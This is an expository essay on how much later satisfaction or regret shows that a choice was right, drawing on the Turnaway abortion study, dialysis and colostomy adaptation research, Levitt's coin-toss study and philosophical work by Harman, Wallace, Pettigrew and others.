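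Between 2008 and 2010, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, recruited women at 30 clinics and interviewed 956 of them by telephone about a week after they had sought an abortion. They then tried to interview each woman every six months for five years. Rocca, Samari and colleagues (2020), in *Emotions and decision rightness over five years following an abortion*, analysed the answers of 667 women who had an abortion. In every round of interviews, about 95% of those who answered said the abortion had been the right decision for them. The researchers counted "don't know" as a no.

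News reports often give the figure as 99%. That number comes from a statistical model in *Decision Rightness and Emotional Responses to Abortion in the United States* (Rocca, Kimport and colleagues, 2015), which covered the first three years. The model predicted the answer of an average participant, which can differ from the average answer. If nine women in ten each have a 99% chance of saying yes and the tenth has a 50% chance, the typical woman's chance is 99% but the average is 94%. The 95% is therefore the better guide to what the women actually said.

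Women could think that having an abortion was the right decision and still feel regret, so cognitive and affective regret clearly differed. The Guttmacher Institute reports that a week after an abortion close to the clinic's time limit, 41% of women felt some regret and 90% felt some relief. Over the next five years, the women's feelings faded, including the pleasant ones. By the end, regret averaged 0.4 and relief 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 4. Women who had found the decision very difficult were much sadder at first than those who had not found it difficult (2.1 compared with 0.7), but after five years the averages were 0.8 and 0.5.

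About 95% of the women already endorsed their decision after a week, so years of adaptation can't explain why they did. They may have known what they wanted, or they may have come to terms with the decision within days. The researchers can't separate these explanations because they first interviewed the women after the abortion.

The women whom clinics turned away changed their minds far more. Snyder (2024), writing for the anti-abortion group Americans United for Life, quotes the researchers' finding that a week after the refusal, 65% still wished they could have had the abortion or weren't sure. That share fell to 12% at the first interview after the birth, 7% around the child's first birthday and 4% at five years. In longer interviews with 15 of the women, some described bonding with the child or good things that had happened since. Women with less social support, and those who had placed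 the baby for adoption, tended to feel worse about the refusal.

The 4% may be too low an estimate for all the women clinics turned away. The study had 231 women in this group, according to *Perceived abortion stigma and psychological well-being over five years*, and the analysis of their feelings covered 161. Some women got an abortion elsewhere, including all but one of those turned away at one clinic. If the women who most wanted an abortion tried hardest to find another clinic, those who remained would have found it easier to accept the refusal.

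Critics have focused on recruitment. The news site Newser reports an anti-abortion activist's objection that about two-thirds of the women the researchers approached refused to take part. Only 37.5% of eligible women agreed, 85% of those completed the first interview, and about 72% of the women in the abortion groups were still taking part in the last two years. Multiplying these figures shows that the five-year results come from roughly 23% of eligible women.

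Rocca and colleagues reply that other large studies have had similar participation rates, and that they have no reason to think women joined because of how their emotions would change. This is a better defence of the trend than of the 95% figure. A woman who felt ashamed of her abortion might well refuse to let a researcher phone her about it twice a year. The women who later dropped out had given much the same answers at the start as those who stayed. That is reassuring about dropout, but it is not evidence about the women who never joined.

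A rough calculation shows how much the refusals could matter. If only 80% of the missing women would have called their abortion right, the overall share would be 0.23 × 95% + 0.77 × 80%, or about 83%. For the overall share to fall below half, fewer than 37% of the missing women would have to call it right. The true figure could therefore be well below 95%, but most women would regret the decision only if the missing women were very different from the others.

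In 2022, *Frontiers in Psychology* published Priscilla Coleman's critique of the study and then retracted it. According to Retraction Watch's *Article that critiqued high-profile abortion study retracted* (2022), observers had raised concerns that the peer review was not objective. The retraction doesn't settle whether the objection about recruitment is valid, which depends on the participation figures.

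### When people accept either outcome

After five years, very few women in either group wished for the opposite outcome.

| | After one week | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Had an abortion: didn't call it the right decision, or weren't sure | About 5% | About 5% |
| Turned away: still wished for the abortion, or weren't sure | 65% | 4% |

Each figure can seem to show that what happened was for the best. ANSIRH's *The Turnaway Study*, a summary by the research group that ran the project, reports that 95% of women who had an abortion called it the right decision. Snyder inverts the figure for women who were denied one, reporting that after five years 96% no longer wished they had had an abortion. Having an abortion and having a child can't both have been the better outcome for the same woman. If nearly everyone comes to accept what happened to them, low regret alone can't show which outcome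 was better.

The same problem affects an assistant's ratings. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant recommended the better of two options. Users endorse the result 95% of the time when it did and 90% of the time when it didn't. An endorsement then raises the chance that the advice was right to only 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or 51%. A user who doesn't endorse the result lowers it to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.10), or 33%. With these invented numbers, a user's failure to endorse the result is much more informative than an endorsement, but it also happens much less often.

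People can only report on the life they led. The woman who moved to another city reported a regret of 3, but she might also have reported a 3 if she had stayed. Nobody can observe both outcomes, so researchers have to compare similar people who ended up with different ones.

The Turnaway Study mainly compared women just under a clinic's time limit for abortion with women just over it, whom the clinics turned away. The women turned away were worse off financially and in their physical health, and the researchers also found harm to their children's well-being. The researchers found no lasting harm to these women's mental health. Women who had an abortion weren't more likely to have depression or anxiety than those turned away. These comparisons reveal differences that the women's acceptance of the outcome would have hidden. They can't settle the moral dispute about abortion, which concerns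 more than the women's welfare. Whether a mother's later gladness can justify the refusal is also a philosophical question.

### Dialysis

People can also adapt to serious illness. In haemodialysis, a machine cleans the blood of patients whose kidneys have failed, usually for about three hours, three times a week. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) compared 49 dialysis patients with 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. For a week, participants carried a handheld computer that beeped at random times, and they recorded their mood at each beep. This method doesn't rely on memory, and it makes it harder for patients to exaggerate how well their lives are going overall.

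| Average mood, from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant) | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Own estimate of a typical week | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Imagining life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagining never having had kidney disease | 1.16 | – |

The patients' mood was 0.13 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The study was too small to rule out a gap of about 0.3 points, but healthy people expected dialysis to lower their mood by more than a full point. The healthy people had predicted how much time they would spend in each mood, so Levine's objection about ambiguous questions is weaker here.

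More surprisingly, the patients also seemed to overlook how well they had adapted. They thought they would have been 0.55 points happier if they had never been ill, about four times the measured gap between the two groups. An assistant that asks patients how much an illness has reduced their happiness could therefore get a wrong answer, even from those who have been ill for years.

The study is limited because the researchers didn't measure anyone's mood before the illness. The patients may also have used "very pleasant" for feelings that a healthy person would call slightly pleasant. Riis and colleagues doubt that they did, partly because the gap between patients' and outsiders' ratings of an illness persists on scales with clearly defined points.

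### Permanent and temporary colostomies

After a colostomy, waste leaves the body through an opening in the abdomen and collects in a bag. Surgeons can later reverse some colostomies, depending mostly on the patient's anatomy. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed 71 people who had recently had a colostomy or a similar operation on the small intestine. The operation was reversible for 41 of them and permanent for 30.

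Between one week and six months after leaving hospital, the average life satisfaction of patients with a permanent colostomy rose from 4.06 to 4.52 out of 7, while that of patients with a reversible one fell from 4.44 to 3.95. On another scale, from the worst possible life (0) to the best (10), the permanent group rose from 5.57 to 6.89 and the reversible group fell from 5.80 to 5.29. This fits the laboratory evidence, which came from much lower-stakes choices such as picking a poster, that people come to terms more readily with final outcomes than with reversible ones.

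But only 33 patients, 19 permanent and 14 temporary, gave usable answers both at the start and after six months. The researchers left out later answers from anyone whose colostomy had already been reversed, so the remaining temporary patients were still waiting, and some may have been unhappy because of a delay or complication. Those who dropped out had been about as satisfied at the start as those who stayed, but a problem could have arisen later. More of the permanent patients had cancer and might have been relieved to survive it. The researchers adjusted for this, but that is hard to do reliably with so few people.

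Smith and colleagues don't recommend permanent colostomies to patients who could have temporary ones. A patient with a reversible colostomy has a real chance of regaining normal bowel function, even if hoping for this makes the wait harder.

Other studies of disability show less adaptation. In two studies, Peeters, Smith and colleagues asked people with new disabilities to predict their well-being, functioning and general health, and followed them over several months. In both, people expected to improve significantly but improved little. They overestimated how well they would adapt, whereas people usually underestimate it. Patients' accounts in interviews also vary. *Psychosocial effects and quality of life after stoma surgery*, a review of interview studies, describes people who gradually adapted and felt grateful for a second chance. In *Self-management experience in adults with colostomies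 due to colorectal cancer*, by contrast, patients described a colostomy as something they could endure but didn't get used to.

### Would patients give up years of life?

People can be content while living with an illness and still value being healthy. Researchers test this with time trade-offs, in which they ask people how much of their remaining life they would give up to live the rest in good health. If someone thinks eight healthy years would be as good as ten years with a colostomy, the value of life with a colostomy is 8 / 10 = 0.8 for that person.

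Riis and colleagues cite a 1978 study in which dialysis patients valued their condition at 0.56 on average, while healthy people put it at 0.39. The study used time trade-offs, so the patients' average is equivalent to giving up 4.4 years out of ten to be healthy. Dialysis has changed since then, and these weren't the patients who carried the handheld computers. Still, patients can be in nearly as good a mood as healthy people yet willing to give up a large part of their lives to be well.

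One explanation is that patients exaggerate how much happier they would be, as those in the 2005 study seemed to. Another is that they care about more than their mood. A patient who can't travel far from a dialysis centre may be cheerful most days and still have good reason to miss travelling. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, distinguish experience utility (how good people feel) from decision utility (the value their choices imply). An assistant that judged treatments only by patients' later moods would place little value on a kidney transplant, even for a patient who would give up years of life to have one.

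Asking people who have lived in both conditions doesn't resolve the problem. Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) surveyed 195 colostomy patients, 100 of whom had had their colostomies reversed, and 567 members of the public. In time trade-offs, the former patients valued life with a colostomy far less than current patients did. Former patients may have forgotten how well they had coped, or current patients may have talked themselves into thinking it isn't so bad or forgotten how much easier life was before. *Measuring Health-State Utility via Cured Patients* considers using former patients to value illnesses because they know both states, but former patients must rely on memory to compare the two.

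### Letting a coin decide

Researchers can't randomly order people to make major life changes, but some people will make the choice by coin toss. For *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2020) set up a website where people struggling with a decision, such as whether to quit a job or end a relationship, chose a question and tossed a virtual coin. Heads generally meant they should make the change within two months, and tails meant they should leave things as they were for at least that long. Levitt collected 22,511 usable tosses and surveyed the participants after two and six months.

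For important decisions, heads made people about 11 percentage points more likely to make the change. After six months, those who had made one were about a point happier than those who hadn't. (The paper describes the happiness scale as having both seven and ten points, but some averages are above seven, so ten seems right.) This simple comparison can't show that the change made people happier, since those who change jobs differ in many ways from those who stay. Levitt therefore compared everyone who got heads with everyone who got tails, because chance alone had separated them:

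effect of changing = (happiness after heads − happiness after tails) / (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails)

The published estimates imply that people who got heads were about 0.24 points happier than those who got tails. Dividing this by 0.112, the difference between the two groups in the share who made the change, gives a gain of about 2.15 points from making the change, with a 95% range from roughly 0.9 to 3.4. The gain applies only to people whose decision the coin swayed, so it doesn't show that a happily married person would benefit from a divorce. For less important decisions, such as whether to go on a diet or dye one's hair, making the change had no clear effect on happiness.

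The division also magnifies errors. It assumes that the coin affected happiness only by changing what people did. But someone who got heads and stayed with a partner anyway might feel guilty about ignoring the coin, or newly committed to the relationship. If such effects shifted average happiness by 0.1 points, the estimate would be wrong by about 0.9 points. Estimates for individual decisions are even less reliable. The one for quitting a job is a gain of 5.2 points, which is hard to believe on a ten-point scale and has a very wide margin of error.

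The participants were also unusual. Most had heard of the experiment through Freakonomics, Levitt's popular books and podcast, and they tended to be young, male and highly educated. They were also willing to consider letting a coin toss decide a serious dilemma. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about major changes. Fear of regret could be one reason, but the study didn't ask people to predict their regret.

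The study also found that after two months, making an important change had strongly increased people's belief that they had decided correctly, but its effect on their happiness was still too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Across all decisions, the correlation between this belief and happiness was only 0.18. A developer who asked users after two months whether they had made the right choice could therefore get an enthusiastic answer without learning whether their lives had improved.

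People who made a change may have told themselves they were happier to avoid regretting it. To check this, Levitt surveyed their friends and relatives. After six months, the friends and relatives rated people who had made an important change 1.41 points happier than those who hadn't, close to the 1.34-point gap in the participants' own ratings. Self-deception therefore doesn't seem to explain the gap, unless participants also convinced their friends and relatives. The survey included too few friends and relatives to repeat the comparison between participants who flipped heads and those who flipped tails.

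### Luck and hindsight

A later report can also mislead because the person now knows how things turned out. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result, even when the result was largely luck. In a 1988 experiment, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey told people about a doctor's decision to operate and the known risk of death. People rated the decision more favorably when told that the patient had survived than when told that the patient had died, although the doctor had known the same things in both cases.

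Outcome bias may partly explain why patients with poor physical results report more regret. But a bad result is sometimes evidence of a bad decision, so an adviser can't dismiss all of this regret as bias. A record of the risks the patient and doctor knew about when they decided would help distinguish the two.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe, after learning a result, that it was more predictable than it seemed at the time. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in 1975 with accounts of unfamiliar historical events, including a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. People who had been told how an event ended rated that ending as more likely than people who had not been told, even when asked to ignore what they knew.

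Later experiments have reproduced the effect with similar stories, but results are mixed when people judge outcomes in their own lives. When Melvin Mark and Steven Mellor studied a layoff in 1991, workers who had lost their jobs were less likely than those who had kept them to say they had seen it coming. In other studies, people who missed out on something they wanted decided afterwards that they had never had much of a chance.

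The effect on regret could therefore go either way. The woman who moved will blame herself more if she decides that the warning signs about the job were obvious, and less if she decides that nobody could have known or that her career was bound to stall wherever she lived. An assistant could save her original estimate of the chance that the job would disappoint her. If she had put it at 30%, neither "it was obvious" nor "nobody could have known" would accurately describe what she believed.

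### People who don't answer

Averaging many reports can cancel out luck if people with good and bad results are equally likely to answer. Suppose a safe treatment works for 90% of patients, who rate it 8, and a risky one works for 60%, who rate it 10. Patients rate either treatment 2 if it fails. If everyone answers, the safe treatment averages 7.4 and the risky one 6.8. But if all the patients whose treatment worked answer and only a quarter of the others do, the averages become 7.8 and 8.9. The risky treatment now scores higher because most of the patients it didn't work for are missing.

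In the coin-toss study, happy people who had made an important change were the most likely to answer the survey. Among people whose friends described them as happier than average after six months, 82% of those who had made such a change responded, compared with 69% of those who hadn't. Among less happy people, the figures were 69% and 64%. The higher response rate among happy people who had changed could be due to chance, but Levitt estimates that it may have exaggerated the simple comparison between people who changed and people who didn't by about 20%. The randomised comparison showed no such problem for important decisions, because happy people were about as likely to answer whether they had got heads or tails.

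Researchers can estimate how much refusals bias a study by following up the people who declined. Riis and colleagues gave a short questionnaire to 126 of the dialysis patients who had declined to join their study, and 79% completed it. Their average mood was 0.74, almost the same as the participants' 0.70. A developer could similarly ask a single question of a random sample of users who haven't responded. This method would still miss people who have died or become too ill to reply.

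## Philosophical arguments about the authority of earlier and later judgements

Five years after seeking an abortion, few women in the Turnaway Study wished for the opposite outcome, whether they had had the abortion or been denied it. People often anticipate this kind of acceptance, and take the expectation that they will be glad of a choice as a reason to make it. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Elizabeth Harman (2009) argued that this reasoning works for many everyday choices but fails for some of the choices that change people most.

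### "I'll be glad I did it"

Harman describes deciding one evening whether to work on a paper or go to a film. She expected to be glad the next day if she worked, so she concluded that she should. She uses "glad" to mean preferring what happened over what would otherwise have happened, which doesn't have to involve feeling cheerful.

The same reasoning looks much worse in other cases. Harman imagines parents whose baby, Stevie, is deaf and could have a cochlear implant, a device that would let him understand speech. If they refuse it, deafness will shape his friendships and character. They will love the man he becomes and won't wish he had turned out completely different, so they conclude that they should refuse. She also discusses a case that the philosopher Derek Parfit also uses, in which a girl of fourteen is thinking of having a child. Waiting would be better for her education and would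 make her a better mother. But if she has a child now, she will love that child and be glad she didn't wait, because waiting would have meant having a different one.

Written out in full, the reasoning is:

1. If I make this choice, I will later prefer to have made it.
2. That preference will be reasonable and won't come from misleading evidence.
3. If I expect to have a reasonable preference later, and to be no worse at judging then than I am now, I should have that preference already.
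4. So I should now prefer to make this choice.
5. So I should make it.

The second premise rules out easy counterexamples, such as a drug that makes people ruin their lives and feel happy about it. Some critics would say that it also rules out the cases of the parents and the young mother, because love has distorted their judgement. Harman disagrees, and thinks the mother can reasonably admit that things would have gone much better if she had waited and still prefer the world in which her child exists.

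She rejects the third premise instead, because what people can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom they love, and that changes. The mother prefers her actual life because she loves her child, but the girl doesn't love that child yet, so she can't use the same reason. The premise is tempting because a similar principle seems right for beliefs. If I know that I will believe something tomorrow on better evidence, I should arguably believe it today, since beliefs are supposed to be true and the truth won't have changed overnight.

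The girl could also use this reasoning to conclude both that she should have a child now and that she should wait, because if she waits and has a son in her twenties, she will be glad of that too. Harman thinks waiting is so much better that having a child at fourteen would be unreasonable, so she would reject the reply that neither choice is wrong.

The girl also can't simply pick the option she would be gladder about, because the worse choice can lead to the stronger gladness. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and can barely support them. A fifth would leave the whole family considerably worse off. If Mary has the baby, she will find the thought of life without it unbearable, but if she doesn't, she will be only mildly glad to have been sensible.

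Harman still accepts later gladness as evidence in ordinary cases. She expected to be glad she had worked on the paper because working on it was the better option. Gladness becomes poor evidence when it comes from love for someone, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. Even when the reasoning is good, gladness is only evidence that the choice was right and does not make it so.

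The deafness example is more controversial because Harman assumes that being deaf is worse for a child than being able to hear. Howard rejects that assumption in *Transforming Others* (2015), but she also finds the parents' reasoning faulty. She studies choices that parents defend by telling a child "you'll be glad I did it". She argues that if gladness that comes from a changed character never counted, parents couldn't appeal to it even to justify piano lessons.

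Howard suggests considering how the child would feel after each option. If he would reasonably be glad of the lessons and would reasonably regret not having had them, his parents are justified in making him go. If he would be glad either way, as Stevie probably would, his later attitude can't settle the question and his parents need other reasons.

Half of Howard's test is a forecast of regret about a path the child may never take, and people often overestimate such regret. Harman also leaves open whether some aversions could make it reasonable to regret the better option, much as love can make it reasonable to be glad of the worse one. If so, a choice could pass Howard's test and still be wrong.

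### Attachments that rule out regret

R. Jay Wallace developed a related view in his 2013 book *The View from Here*. In *Précis of The View from Here*, Wallace (2016) defines affirmation as a preference, similar to an intention, that something in the past should not have been different. The opposite attitude is all-in regret, which people feel when they would change the past if they could. Nobody can affirm an event and feel all-in regret about it at the same time.

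Wallace argues that affirming something commits a person to affirming whatever was necessary for it, which he calls the affirmation dynamic. For example, a mother who affirms her child's existence is committed to affirming her decision to conceive. She can still believe that the decision was wrong, even though she cannot regret it.

Wallace applies this to an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which the painter Gauguin abandons his family in Paris to paint in Tahiti. As Wallace reads him, Williams thought that artistic success would justify the decision afterwards, because a successful Gauguin couldn't regret it. Wallace agrees that Gauguin couldn't regret the decision but denies that this justifies it.

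Wallace (2016), in *Replies to Symposiasts on The View from Here*, discusses a different reading by the philosopher Carla Bagnoli. She takes Williams to mean that Gauguin's artistic projects gave him good enough reason to leave, and that this explains why he can reasonably lack regret later. Gauguin's lack of regret is evidence that he had good reasons if those reasons explain it, but it is no evidence of whether he should have gone if he lacks regret because he has become attached to his paintings.

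The affirmation dynamic leads to disturbing conclusions. If a child's great-grandparents met as refugees from a war, then on Wallace's view the child's parents may be committed to affirming the war, because the child wouldn't exist without it. But nobody would take the parents' love for the child as evidence that the war was good, and a mother's love for her child seems equally poor evidence that she was right to conceive at fourteen.

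It is debatable whether affirmation has to spread like this. A commuter can be glad she took an umbrella, given that it rained, without being glad of the rain. Perhaps a mother can be glad to have her child, given that she conceived, without taking a view of the decision. Wallace admits that this attitude is coherent but thinks people don't usually see those they love this way. He points out that nearly everyone who has written about the young mother assumes she can't regret her decision, but philosophers' shared assumption may be weak evidence of how mothers feel.

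People can also have mixed feelings. Wallace accepts that Gauguin could be glad on balance and still be deeply sorry for what his family suffered. The young mother could wish that she had been able to have the very same child later. So although being glad of a choice and judging that it was right both count as retrospective endorsement, a person can do one without the other.

This makes the Turnaway results harder to interpret, because women who had an abortion were asked whether it had been right, while women who were denied one were asked whether they still wished they could have had it. A mother in the second group might no longer wish for the abortion and still think the clinic should have provided it.

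### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story to explain adaptive preferences. As Howard describes Elster's account, people form these preferences unconsciously because their options have narrowed, and end up preferring something they can still have. Elster objects to how the preference arises, so he can distrust it without claiming that what the person now prefers is bad.

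Howard applies this to a story by the journalist A. J. Liebling about an old clown from the Fratellini family. The clown's father broke his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically, and in old age the clown blessed him for it. Howard looks for an objection that even a father devoted to clowning would have to accept. Because breaking the boy's legs would rule out many other lives, the father couldn't know whether his son would later be glad because he loved clowning or because he was making the best of what was left. If the father left the boy's legs alone, the son would probably be glad of that too, and there would be no such doubt about why.

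Howard thinks Stevie's parents are in a different position, because they can reasonably deny that deafness would significantly reduce his options. Many people would dispute this. Elster's definition avoids an argument about whether deafness is worse than hearing, but it can lead to a similar argument about which options a deaf person has.

John Rawls imagined a psychiatrist who forces a patient to undergo a treatment that replaces her philosophical beliefs. Rawls thought that even if she later approves, her approval wouldn't justify the treatment. Howard agrees that the psychiatrist can't justify the treatment just by predicting approval that the treatment itself will produce. But all values have causes, and parents shape their children's values without asking permission. Howard thinks it matters whether the patient can defend her new values with reasons of her own.

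These examples suggest ways to tell rationalisation from learning or a considered change of values. Suppose the woman who moved to another city now says that her career matters less than she used to think. If she has learned something, she should be able to name a fact that would have changed her mind before she left. For instance, she may have found out that the promotion she wanted would have kept her away from home most of the week.

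If she has rationalised, her opinion may depend on what she can still have. One could lower the branch to test whether the fox really thinks the grapes are sour. Similarly, if her old employer offered her the job back and she accepted at once, she probably never stopped caring about her career. Time trade-off questions can also serve as a test, since cheerful patients who would give up years of life to be healthy still want to be healthy.

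If her values have changed after reflection, she should be able to turn the job down for reasons that don't depend on already having moved. It may also help to explain to her how her opinion could have arisen. Psychological defences work best unnoticed, so a rationalisation should weaken once she sees it as one, while an opinion based on good reasons should survive the explanation.

None of these tests is conclusive. A rationalisation can become so settled that it persists even after a job offer, and an excuse can turn out to be true. The young mother's gladness would pass most of these tests. She wouldn't exchange her child for another, she can explain why, and she isn't troubled by knowing that her love causes the gladness. Later gladness can therefore be sincere, reasonable and free of self-deception and still be poor evidence that the choice was right.

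### The case for the later self

The later self knows what the outcome is like. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that some experiences, such as having a child, teach people things they couldn't have learned any other way and may also change what they care about most. If Paul is right, someone without children can't work out how good parenthood would be for them just by imagining it carefully. Describing a future week hour by hour may reduce focalism, but it can't supply this knowledge.

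Parents may approve of having had children because they have learned what raising a child is like or because their values have changed. Learning makes them better informed, which is a reason to trust their judgement. But if they have come to care more about their children than about seeing friends, they are judging by a new standard, and it isn't obvious why that standard should override the old one. It can be very hard to tell how much of their approval comes from learning and how much from the change in values.

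The later self also has to live with the result. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a trip at age ninety to a theme park with terrifying rides if he pays an extra £50 now. Erik would love the trip today but probably won't at ninety. It would be odd for him to pay for it just because he likes such rides now.

Cureton (2016) discusses a more serious case, in which a woman suddenly becomes disabled and loses all sense of purpose. In her despair she thinks it prudent to give up on life, although she would soon adopt different values that would make it meaningful again. Many people would consider it irrational for her to let herself die, a judgement that is hard to explain if only her present values count.

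But the later self has lived through only one of the options. The young mother knows what it is like to raise her child, but she has to imagine the life she would have had if she had waited, and she may know little more about that life than she did at fourteen.

### The case for the earlier self

The earlier self has to make the choice, and can use only the beliefs and values it has at the time. Some philosophers who think that reasons depend on desires go further and hold that only a person's current desires are a fundamental source of reasons, as Shemmer explains in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*. On this view, what someone will want in twenty years matters now only if it connects with something she already cares about, such as her own future happiness.

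People sometimes want to protect their values from their later selves. Pettigrew imagines Fernando, who can make a binding promise to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities. Fernando wants to make the promise, but knows that after he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children. Pettigrew thinks that Fernando should make it. His later self will go without the money, but that doesn't seem to give it a veto.

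The outcome of a choice can't have influenced the earlier self's verdict on it. This matters for nudges, which steer people by how options are presented, without taking any option away. One test of a nudge's legitimacy is whether people approve of it afterwards. Pettigrew has also discussed an objection to this test from Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, which is that people may approve of a nudge only because it led to an experience that changed their values.

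Later preferences can be a bad guide even when values stay the same. In an example from Parfit, a patient knows on Thursday that she will have either a very painful operation on Saturday or a less painful one on Sunday. She would choose the Sunday operation. But if she woke up on Sunday unable to remember whether she had already had the Saturday operation, she would hope that she had, because then the pain would be over. Harman thinks this hope may well be reasonable on Sunday, but it would be no reason on Thursday to choose the worse operation.

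However, earlier preferences can be adaptive too. A girl who grows up believing that university isn't for people like her may turn down a place without expecting to regret it. Her upbringing may have distorted her judgement, even though the outcome of the choice hasn't. People judging before a choice avoid only the distortions that the choice itself would cause, and they still make the forecasting errors psychologists have found.

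### Giving every self a say

Pettigrew's own proposal gives weight to all of a person's selves. He compares a person to a corporation made up of her past, present and future selves, with the present self as chief executive. She should rely on her present beliefs about what will happen, but take everyone's values into account. If she knows what an option will lead to, its value is a weighted average:

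U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃

Here U₁, U₂ and U₃ are the values that her past, present and future selves give to that result, and the weights α₁, α₂ and α₃ add up to 1. The future self is the one she would become if she chose that option. When the result is uncertain, she works out U for each possible result, multiplies it by that result's probability and adds up the products.

Suppose the woman deciding whether to move weighs only the ratings of her present and future selves. She currently rates staying at 7 and moving at 5. If she stays, she will still rate that life at 7, but if she moves, she will come to rate her new life at 8. With equal weights, moving scores 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 8 = 6.5, which is less than 7, so she should stay. If her future self has three-quarters of the weight, moving scores 7.25 and she should go. The options are equal when her future self has two-thirds of the weight.

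Pettigrew bases the weights on how closely the selves are connected, for example by shared memories and beliefs, similar values, or having benefited from each other's sacrifices. A future self with very different values therefore gets less weight. This stops Fernando's later self from determining the decision just by caring about the money more and more intensely.

On this account, "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning relies on the wrong comparison even in everyday choices. Pettigrew gives the example of a diner choosing between two menus, each of which comes with a pill that changes her tastes. The first menu serves lemon sorbet, and its pill makes her love sorbet but love dark chocolate ice cream even more. The second serves the ice cream, and its pill makes her hate it, but hate sorbet slightly more. After the first menu she will wish she had been served ice cream, while after the second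 she will be glad she wasn't served sorbet. She should clearly choose the first, because she will love what she eats, whereas the second would leave her with no regret but a dessert she hated.

In *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), Krister Bykvist considers a person who knows that she will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she stays single. He argues that only how she would feel about each life while leading it counts. Suppose she would rate marriage at 6 if she married and single life at 4 if she stayed single. On this view, she should marry, even if as a wife she would rate single life at 8.

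This idea favours moving, since the woman would give her new life an 8 and her old one a 7. Under Pettigrew's proposal with equal weights, her present dislike of moving was enough to keep her at home. The difference between the two views therefore matters most when someone is reluctant to become a person who would be perfectly content.

Taken by itself, Bykvist's principle seems too favourable to the clown's father, because it depends on whether the son is content and not on how he became content. Pettigrew can give little weight to a self whose values a drug has transformed, but his weights depend on how connected two selves are, not on why their values differ. A self whose values changed through years of careful thought could therefore count for as little as one whose values a drug changed just as much. Pettigrew says that his list of factors is probably incomplete, so he could add one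 for how the change came about. Both proposals also require comparisons between selves who may use different standards, so an 8 from a contented clown may not mean the same as an 8 from someone with more options.

### Decision utility and experienced utility

Another possible authority is experienced utility, or how the person feels from moment to moment. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, show how far it can differ from the decision utility implied by people's choices. They imagine a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. Every morning he has forgotten the shock, so he doesn't mind which toaster he uses. The two toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utility.

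People with normal memories make related mistakes, because they remember an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. In one experiment, 32 people put a hand in painfully cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The long trial began the same way but continued for another 30 seconds while the water gradually warmed to 15°C, which still hurt. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 69% chose the long one.

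Most participants reported that the pain eased noticeably during the extra half-minute, from an average of 8.5 to 4.4 out of 14. If 8.5 was also their worst moment, the average of peak and end was 8.5 for the short trial and about 6.5 for the long one, even though the long trial included all the pain of the short one and more.

Kahneman and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't have this problem. They start from three assumptions. Adding a neutral period changes nothing, making any moment better never makes the whole worse, and replacing one part with a better part makes the whole better. They prove that total utility must then rank experiences by

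∫ v(u(t)) dt

where u(t) is how good or bad the person feels at time t, and v rescales these feelings while keeping neutral at zero. This is the area under a graph of feeling against time, so the length of an experience matters but the order of its moments doesn't.

By this measure, someone's later opinion of an experience is only one piece of evidence about it, and memory can distort that opinion. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that some addicts don't regret their addiction because they remember how intense its pleasures were and neglect how briefly they lasted. If so, their lack of regret rests partly on a mistake about their past.

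The researchers offer the measure for cases where people have already decided, on other grounds, that experience is what counts. They don't claim that pleasure and pain are all that matters.

### Should patients or the public value illness?

Health economists face a similar choice between points of view when they compare treatments using quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1 QALY and a year of illness as some fraction. To set that fraction, economists can ask members of the public to imagine the illness, as the earlier self would, or ask patients, who resemble the later self.

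The choice between patients' and the public's values can affect who gets treated. The 1978 values for life on dialysis were 0.56 from patients and 0.39 from healthy people, so ten years on dialysis are worth 5.6 QALYs by the patients' values and 3.9 by the public's. A cure that replaced those years with ten healthy ones would add 4.4 QALYs by the patients' values and 6.1 by the public's. Using the patients' values therefore favours keeping people alive on dialysis, while using the public's favours curing or preventing kidney disease.

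Patients know what the illness is like, and healthy people tend to overlook how far they would adapt. But patients may rate their lives more highly because they have lowered their hopes. If so, using their ratings makes a cure look less valuable just because they have coped well. The public pays for public healthcare, which gives it some claim to set priorities but no special knowledge of illness.

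Asking patients instead of healthy people to complete a time trade-off changes who answers but not the question, because both groups express a preference. Dolan and Kahneman (2008), in *Interpretations of utility and their implications for the valuation of health*, argue that economists are unlikely to learn much from decision utility about what different experiences are like, and should move towards measuring experienced utility. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) had explored this approach for economic appraisal more generally, as a possible way to avoid people's errors in forecasting their feelings.

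Someone who cares about more than how patients feel could accept all this evidence and still reject the proposal. Kahneman took a more moderate position in *QALYs versus Experience* (Kahneman, 2008), a lecture to the Office of Health Economics, a British research organisation. He saw reasonable grounds for measuring both kinds of utility and consulting both patients and the public, because no single measure is enough.

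### When regret fades but the loss remains

How much a later report should count also depends on what makes a life go well. Suppose a pianist turns down an operation on his hand and can never play again. He regrets the decision bitterly for a year. Two years after that, the regret has gone and he is as cheerful as ever.

Hedonists hold that well-being consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. On this view, the year of regret counts against his decision, but after that he is worse off only if playing would have made him happier. Even hedonists shouldn't assume that the loss ended with his regret, because he may be cheerful now and still have missed a great deal of joy.

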